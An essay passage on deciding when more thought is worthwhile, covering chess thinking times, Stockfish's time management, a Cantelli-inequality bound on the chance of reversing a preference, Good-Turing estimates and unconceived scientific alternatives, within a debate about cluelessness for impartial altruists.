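Researchers have trained language models to ration their reasoning in a similar way. In 2024 Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues used a reward that penalized reasoning that did not improve the answer, and the models reasoned more briefly with about the same accuracy. In 2025 Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained models to keep to a length stated in the prompt, so the user decides how much the model should think about a question. In both cases training takes far more computation than any one answer, but that computation can be spread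 over a great many answers.

### Thinking time in online chess

People also have to learn when to think, and players in timed chess games have good reason to learn it well because they lose if their clock runs out. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined 519 million moves from 12.49 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019, under 11 different time limits.

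For each position, the researchers used the chess program Stockfish to compare the move it selects when looking one move ahead with the move it selects when searching to a depth of 15. They treated the deep search as correct and defined the benefit of computation as the difference in the player's chance of winning between the two moves, which is zero if both searches select the same move. In one position with a high benefit, the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen, but the deep search shows that the opponent can then sacrifice a rook and force checkmate. Offering to exchange queens prevents the checkmate.

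Under all 11 time limits, players took longer when the benefit was higher. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The relationship was closer for stronger players, though the researchers call the difference modest. Correlations within a game were fairly weak for all players, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

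Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they think, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit players might expect. They treated the value of each of the five most promising moves as uncertain and averaged the benefit over the possible values. The expected benefit is high when several moves might turn out to be best and low when one is clearly ahead. It predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did, and players took longer when it was high even in positions where thinking would not have changed the move. But the researchers based the uncertainty about each move on how much the deep search changed its value, which a player could only guess. They describe this as a simplification.

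They also used the games to measure how much spending time lowered a player's chance of winning, by calculating how often players won from positions of similar quality with different amounts of time left. Each additional second spent on a move lowered that chance by more than the previous second did, and the reduction was larger when the player had little time left. A player who took account of this would spend longer on a move when thinking had a higher benefit, but less than twice as long when the benefit doubled. Players' actual thinking times followed this pattern.

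Players should also move faster as the clock runs down, if the position and the benefit of thinking are the same. Real players adjusted less than this, and they moved faster with plenty of time or little time left than they did in between. The researchers suggest that people prepare their opening moves in advance, so early thinking is worth less to them than the model assumes.

The study can't show that players work out the value of thinking, and Russek and colleagues don't claim that they do. A player who slows down when two or three moves look about equally good would produce much the same results. That would be a rule learned from practice, and it would involve no regress, since noticing that moves look close takes hardly any time. The rule would work badly when one move looks clearly best but has a refutation the player hasn't seen, because nothing about the position would prompt her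 to slow down.

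## Estimating whether an unconsidered alternative would change the decision

A chess player's record might give her a reason to slow down even when nothing about the position does. If her choice has often changed when she looked longer, it may well change again. People disagree about how far this kind of inference can go, mainly those who want to do as much good as possible and worry that they can't tell which actions do good.

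In *Cluelessness* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that people can't justify preferring one action to another on the basis of impartial altruism, the aim of improving the world for everyone equally, however distant in space or time. To prefer action A to action B on this basis, a person must in some sense expect that an idealized version of herself, able to add up all the consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value. In his view, her grasp of the consequences is too coarse to support that expectation for any pair of actions, so she should suspend judgement between them. She can still choose for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

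Part of his evidence is that people trying to do good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project, so they probably have more to discover. For example, a campaign against eating beef looks good for animals, but people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, which spend more days in factory farms for each calorie they provide.

DiGiovanni doesn't extend this to everyday decisions. The inspector knows how kitchens and test strips work and has a long record of similar cases, whereas nobody has a record of effects on the whole future.

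DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, represents coarse understanding with a range of expected values instead of a single one. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details. His example is research on controlling AI systems, which he guesses could change the probability of an AI takeover by −2 to +1 percentage points. If avoiding a takeover is worth 1,000 units, that effect is worth between −10 and +20. A side benefit of 5 units would move the range to between −5 and +25, which still includes negative values. He says he made the numbers up, because his point is that nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

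In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques of this argument and received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). In one of them, *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West (2026) replies that the campaigner already had both facts about beef and had only failed to put them together. He argues that being unaware of a consideration is ordinary logical uncertainty, and that a reasoner can estimate how much of it she has left.

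### A bound on the chance of a reversal

Let v be the amount by which A now looks better than B, and V* the amount by which A would look better after unlimited thought. West assumes that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of her own revisions, so v equals her expected value of V*, and her successive estimates form a martingale. The same condition is why the reasoner who spent an hour looking for a proof and found nothing lowered her credence from 0.6 to 0.5.

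West then defines R as the expected sum of the squares of her future revisions. Suppose v is 3, the next revision will be 2 and the last will be 1, each equally likely to be up or down. R is then 4 + 1 = 5. V* is equally likely to be 6, 4, 2 or 0, and its average squared distance from 3 is also 5. In general R equals the variance of V*, because in a martingale the expected value of the next revision is zero, whatever the earlier revisions were.

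Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, now limits the chance that further thought would reverse the preference:

P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

To prove the bound, let X = V* − v, which has mean 0 and mean square R. Take any positive number t. If a reversal happens, X is at most −v, so (t − X)² is at least (t + v)². The mean of (t − X)² is R + t². The probability that a nonnegative quantity reaches a given positive level is at most its mean divided by that level, so the probability of a reversal is at most (R + t²)/(t + v)². Setting t = R/v minimizes this and gives the formula above, R/(R + v²).

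For v = 3 the bound is as follows:

| R | Highest possible chance of a reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 27 | 75% |

These figures are worst cases. If V* followed a bell curve, the chance would be about 0.1% at R = 1 and 16% at R = 9. The worst case at R = 1 is a 90% chance that thinking raises the estimated advantage slightly, to 3⅓, and a 10% chance that it reduces the advantage to zero. Searches for unconsidered alternatives often have this pattern, with most finding nothing and a few changing the estimate greatly, so using the bell curve's lower figures would be a mistake.

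West proposes that the reasoner keep thinking until the bound falls below a chosen level, but a high chance of a reversal doesn't always make more thought worthwhile. Thinking benefits her only if V* turns out to be negative, and the benefit is then the amount by which V* is below zero. Her expected benefit is at most (√(v² + R) − v)/2, which for v = 3 is 0.08 at R = 1 and 0.62 at R = 9. If thinking would reduce her payoff by 1, she should choose A immediately even at R = 9, where the bound allows a 50% chance that she would change her mind.

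### Estimating R from past revisions

West treats DiGiovanni's historical argument as a way to estimate R, since past revisions are evidence about the size of future ones. He suggests a "stick-breaking" model, named for repeatedly breaking a piece off what is left of a stick, but doesn't work it out. If each consideration resolves about the same fraction of the remaining uncertainty, the amounts resolved so far indicate how much is left.

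Suppose the squares of a reasoner's revisions so far are 16, 8, 4 and 2. Each is half the one before, so the rest should be 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to R = 2. With v = 3, the bound is 18%. If the next revision has a square of 9 instead of 1, the revisions aren't shrinking as fast as she thought, and she has to raise R. In West's illustration, an unexpectedly large revision at the sixth step increases the remaining uncertainty.

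The answer depends heavily on how fast the revisions shrink. Suppose the latest square was 2 and v is still 3:

| Each square compared with the one before | R | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 8 | 47% |
| 90% | 18 | 67% |

Four revisions aren't enough to tell these cases apart reliably, because real revisions don't shrink smoothly. If they don't shrink at all, R is infinite and the bound is useless. West accepts this and says that people whose estimates changed wildly every day because of a new consideration could put no limit on how confused they were.

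Another problem is that R is the reasoner's own estimate. Before the inspector thought of contaminated strips, she expected almost nothing to change her mind, so her R and her bound were both close to zero. The inequality was true of her beliefs, but she could learn nothing about the strips from it. To get a useful R, she would have needed to check how often her conclusions had changed in earlier cases.

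The assumption that revisions have no predictable direction is easier to defend. West argues that if someone can foresee that more thought will lower her estimate, she should lower it now, since otherwise a bookmaker who knew her plans could profit from the drift. He compares this with logical inductors, which are algorithms that update their probabilities so that no efficient betting strategy with bounded risk can make unlimited profit from them. That guarantee is for an algorithm that runs forever, so it doesn't cover a person's estimates at a particular time. But she can correct for a drift she knows about. If her estimates for new projects usually fall by 1 as she thinks more, she should lower her current estimate from 3 to 2, which raises the bound at R = 1 from 10% to 20%.

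### Whether there is one number to revise

West's formula needs a single value of v, but DiGiovanni thinks that the person's evidence and principles don't determine one. In his view, the range of expected values doesn't represent uncertainty about a number that she would settle on after more thought.

West and DiGiovanni disagree most clearly about consequences that nobody has thought of. West needs only that v already includes whatever she expects of them. If three of the last four considerations counted against A, for example, she should expect more of the same and lower v in advance. She does not need to assume that the good and bad consequences will cancel out. DiGiovanni rejects that assumption because learning of one new consequence should change what a person expects of the others.

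It is hard to say by how much, though. DiGiovanni points out that she would need to know how likely she was to come across each consideration, given what else there is to find. The ideas that occur to people depend on what interests them, whom they talk to and whether they want to act. If her friends are all critics of A, that may be why three of the four considerations she has found are objections.

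This shows that v should often be a range, but not that the range always includes zero. Suppose v could reasonably be anything from 2 to 4, and R anything from 1 to 4. The bound then varies from 6% to 50%, but A is still better by DiGiovanni's own rule because it comes out ahead at every value of v. If v could be anything from −1 to 2, neither his rule nor West's formula gives an answer. So their disagreement is mostly about how wide the range is for real decisions. DiGiovanni accepts that someone could show his claim fails for a particular pair of actions, though he thinks the burden of proof is high.

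### What Stockfish does

West's main example is chess, where unlimited computation would reveal every consequence of every move. He says that how long Stockfish searches depends partly on how often its best move has changed, and he treats this as a version of DiGiovanni's historical argument.

The program's source code confirms that it searches longer when its choice keeps changing. Like most chess programs, it searches a position to a small depth, then a slightly greater one, and so on. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Time Management* explains that this lets a program stop at any point and fall back on the best move from the last completed search. After each search, a 2025 version of Stockfish recalculates how long to spend on the move. It starts from a planned time and adjusts it for three things:

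- It keeps a count of changes of best move, halving the count before each new search. When it runs as a single process, it multiplies the planned time by 0.99 plus 1.85 times the count.
- It allows more time if its evaluation of the position has been falling.
- If the best move last changed more than eight searches ago, it cuts the time to a little under half of what it would otherwise be.

One change of best move therefore raises the multiplier from 0.99 to 2.84. If no more changes follow, the multiplier falls to 1.92 after the next search, then 1.46, then 1.22. The program stops once it has used the resulting time or reached a fixed maximum. It can stop sooner if it has spent 97% of its effort on a single move.

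This rule doesn't estimate v, R or the probability of a reversal. The code also doesn't test whether the best move has stayed the same for three searches, which is why the program stops in West's illustration.

The developers' notes on their changes show where the rule came from. Blass (2013), in *Dev Builds » 20130826-1729*, made the program move faster when its main line of play was stable and gave it more time when the best move changed. xoto10 (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200916-1856*, doubled the effect of changes in the best move, based on two tests in which the program played games. In the slower test, the new version won 10,383 games, lost 9,877 and drew 166,132.

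Pedro Afonso objected that chess heuristics work only because programmers have trained them on huge numbers of similar games. West replied that Cantelli's theorem supports the stopping rule. The theorem holds for any martingale, but it doesn't explain why Stockfish multiplies its count by 1.85. West conceded that the estimate of R depends on how similar new cases are to old ones. The heuristics may have problems even in chess. Berger, in *Stockfish time management*, complains that from a balanced starting position the program uses about a quarter of its time on the first move and more than half by the seventh, although this is one user's report.

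Stockfish is thus good evidence that recent changes of mind are a useful sign that more thought is worth the time, at least when developers can tune the rule over hundreds of thousands of games. An altruist gets no such feedback. Stockfish also starts with a list of every legal move, so it is more like the person guessing a digit of π than the inspector.

Chess could still properly test West's method. He suggests running a program with different settings to see whether only a finely tuned rule works. One could also estimate R for thousands of positions from the program's early revisions, then search each position much more deeply. If the deeper search reversed the choice in 25% of the positions where the bound was 10%, the method of estimating R would be wrong.

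### When a large consideration comes late

West's stopping point also depends on the order in which considerations come to mind. He assumes a roughly "size-biased" order, in which the chance that a consideration comes next is proportional to its size. If three considerations have sizes 6, 3 and 1, the largest comes first 60% of the time and last about 8% of the time. If every order were equally likely, it would come last 33% of the time.

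West calls this his key controversial claim and defends it with an example. When choosing between two research projects, he would think early on about how soon each could finish and how useful its results would be, and only much later about which one his friend Bob finds cooler. Bob's opinion may turn out to matter most if Bob becomes an influential politician, but West says this order was still correct given what he believed.

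But West had already thought of Bob when he decided to leave Bob until last. Nobody can rank a consideration before thinking of it. The inspector thought of contaminated strips last, though she would have ranked them above everything else on her list. The sampling model partly supports West, because more probable hypotheses tend to come to mind earlier. But the size of a consideration also depends on the stakes, so an unlikely but disastrous outcome can be a large consideration and still come to mind late.

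Small recent revisions may therefore mean either that there is little left to find or that each new idea is similar to the last. If the inspector considers a sick cook, then a broken fridge, then a dirty chopping board, her estimate will move less each time. R will eventually fall far enough that, according to the bound, she should report the kitchen.

West also argues that if the order were often bad, there would be many cases of people thinking hard about a question and only later noticing something decisive that they could have worked out at the start. He finds few convincing ones, though he admits that persuasive data are hard to assemble. Most of the good examples he knows of involve facts that nobody had at the time.

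A forum discussion, *What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip you're aware of?*, shows why people count the cases differently. One participant thought that altruists had mostly changed their minds because of new evidence, not new hypotheses. DiGiovanni replied that in many of these cases people had vaguely known that a project might backfire, but gave the risk too little weight because they didn't know specifically how it would happen. Whether such a case counts as an unconsidered alternative depends on how specific a thought must be to count as considering the alternative. A useful count would need to fix this in advance and include the decisions that nobody had reason to reverse.

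The effect of an alternative is even harder to estimate when the alternative needs a new concept. Kepler could have revised his estimates for years, watched the revisions shrink, and concluded that he had little left to learn about why planets move. The idea that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it would then have introduced new considerations, and he could not have used his earlier revisions to estimate how much they would matter.

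### Counting the considerations that came up once

A different method estimates how likely the next consideration is to be new, without assuming that large ones come first. Good, the statistician who wrote about dynamic probability, published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on codebreaking during the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next draw is new ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

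Suppose twenty inspectors see the five positive strips, and each privately writes down one reason the conclusion that the kitchen is careless might be wrong. Six answers occur only once. The chance that a twenty-first inspector would mention something new is about 6/20, or 30%.

The estimate works because we can set aside each answer in turn and check whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other nineteen. Only the six answers that nobody else gave would have been new. Averaged over many groups of inspectors, the estimate equals the chance of something new after nineteen answers, which is nearly the same as the chance after twenty. For a single group of twenty, though, it could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

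Answers given more than once also help estimate how many new answers to expect. Suppose that besides the six answers given once, three were given twice, one three times and one five times, for twenty answers in all. Good and George Toulmin showed in 1956 that the expected number of new answers from another twenty people is the number of answers given once, minus the number given twice, plus the number given three times, and so on with alternating signs. Here this is 6 − 3 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 5. The formula becomes unreliable when the new group is much larger than the original one.

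Most new considerations don't change a decision, so the inspector can apply the same argument to only those that would. Suppose one of the six single answers, such as contaminated strips, would stop her from reporting the kitchen. The chance that the next person mentions something both new and decisive is then about 1/20, or 5%. This estimate is more relevant to her decision than the 30%, but it rests on one answer, so the true figure could well be 1% or 15%.

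The estimate depends on the inspectors answering independently. A person can't apply the method to her own list of considerations, because she writes each one down only once, so the estimate would always be 100%. A group that discusses the question aloud has the same problem, since people avoid repeating what others have said. If the inspectors all took the same training course, the method will correctly estimate how likely the next graduate of that course is to add something new, but not how likely a chemist is to do so.

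The estimate also can't detect ideas that nobody in the group is able to have. Twenty astronomers in 1605 might have given only three explanations of why planets move, with at least two astronomers giving each one. The estimated chance that a twenty-first astronomer would give a new explanation would have been 0%. That would have been roughly right, but it would not have shown that an explanation was missing.

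### Unconceived alternatives in the history of science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses a longer track record, which includes cases where scientists lacked the concepts for the alternative. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they had ruled out every rival they could think of, even though the evidence supported a theory nobody had yet conceived of about as well. Later scientists thought of that theory and accepted it. He concludes that today's scientists are probably in the same position, at least in fundamental theory.

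One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. A child would then resemble its parent because the parent's body helped produce the material the child inherits. Francis Galton later suggested that parent and child are alike because both develop from the same inherited material. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered this kind of explanation.

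An older argument, which the philosopher Larry Laudan made famous in 1981, is that current theories are probably false because many successful past theories turned out to be false. Stanford instead bases his inference on theorists' ability to think of rival theories. The objection that current theories are much better tested than Darwin's theory of heredity therefore doesn't answer him, unless scientists have also become better at thinking of rivals.

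Michael Devitt argued in 2011 that scientists have probably become better at thinking of alternatives because their methods have improved, so early failures are a poor guide to the present. Ludwig Fahrbach pointed out the same year that scientists have done most of their work since 1950, and that their best theories have been fairly stable since then. If the chance of discovering a rival theory depends on the amount of research, recent decades should count as much stronger evidence than the nineteenth century. Kyle Stanford has replied that peer review and competition for grants make modern scientists more cautious, and so less likely to explore radical alternatives. On that account, theories have been stable partly because scientists have done less to look for radical alternatives.

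Anjan Chakravartty accepts that unconceived alternatives exist but doubts that they matter much, because a new theory often keeps the parts of the old one that made it successful. Stanford replies that scientists usually couldn't tell beforehand which parts would last.

Case studies can't show how often scientists miss a rival theory, because historians tend to write about cases where someone found one. To estimate a rate, one could choose fifty theories at random from textbooks of 1900 and count how many have since been replaced by a rival that the evidence of 1900 already supported. This count would still leave out rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

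A reasoner who has to act can often avoid the question, because a new theory may leave her decision unchanged. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's theory replaced it, because the two give almost identical results for anything as slow as a lorry. Stanford himself recommends using well-tested theories to make predictions without believing everything they imply, which works within the range where people have tested them. Someone comparing the effects of two actions on the next million years has no tested range to rely on, so DiGiovanni's argument is much more plausible for her than for the inspector.
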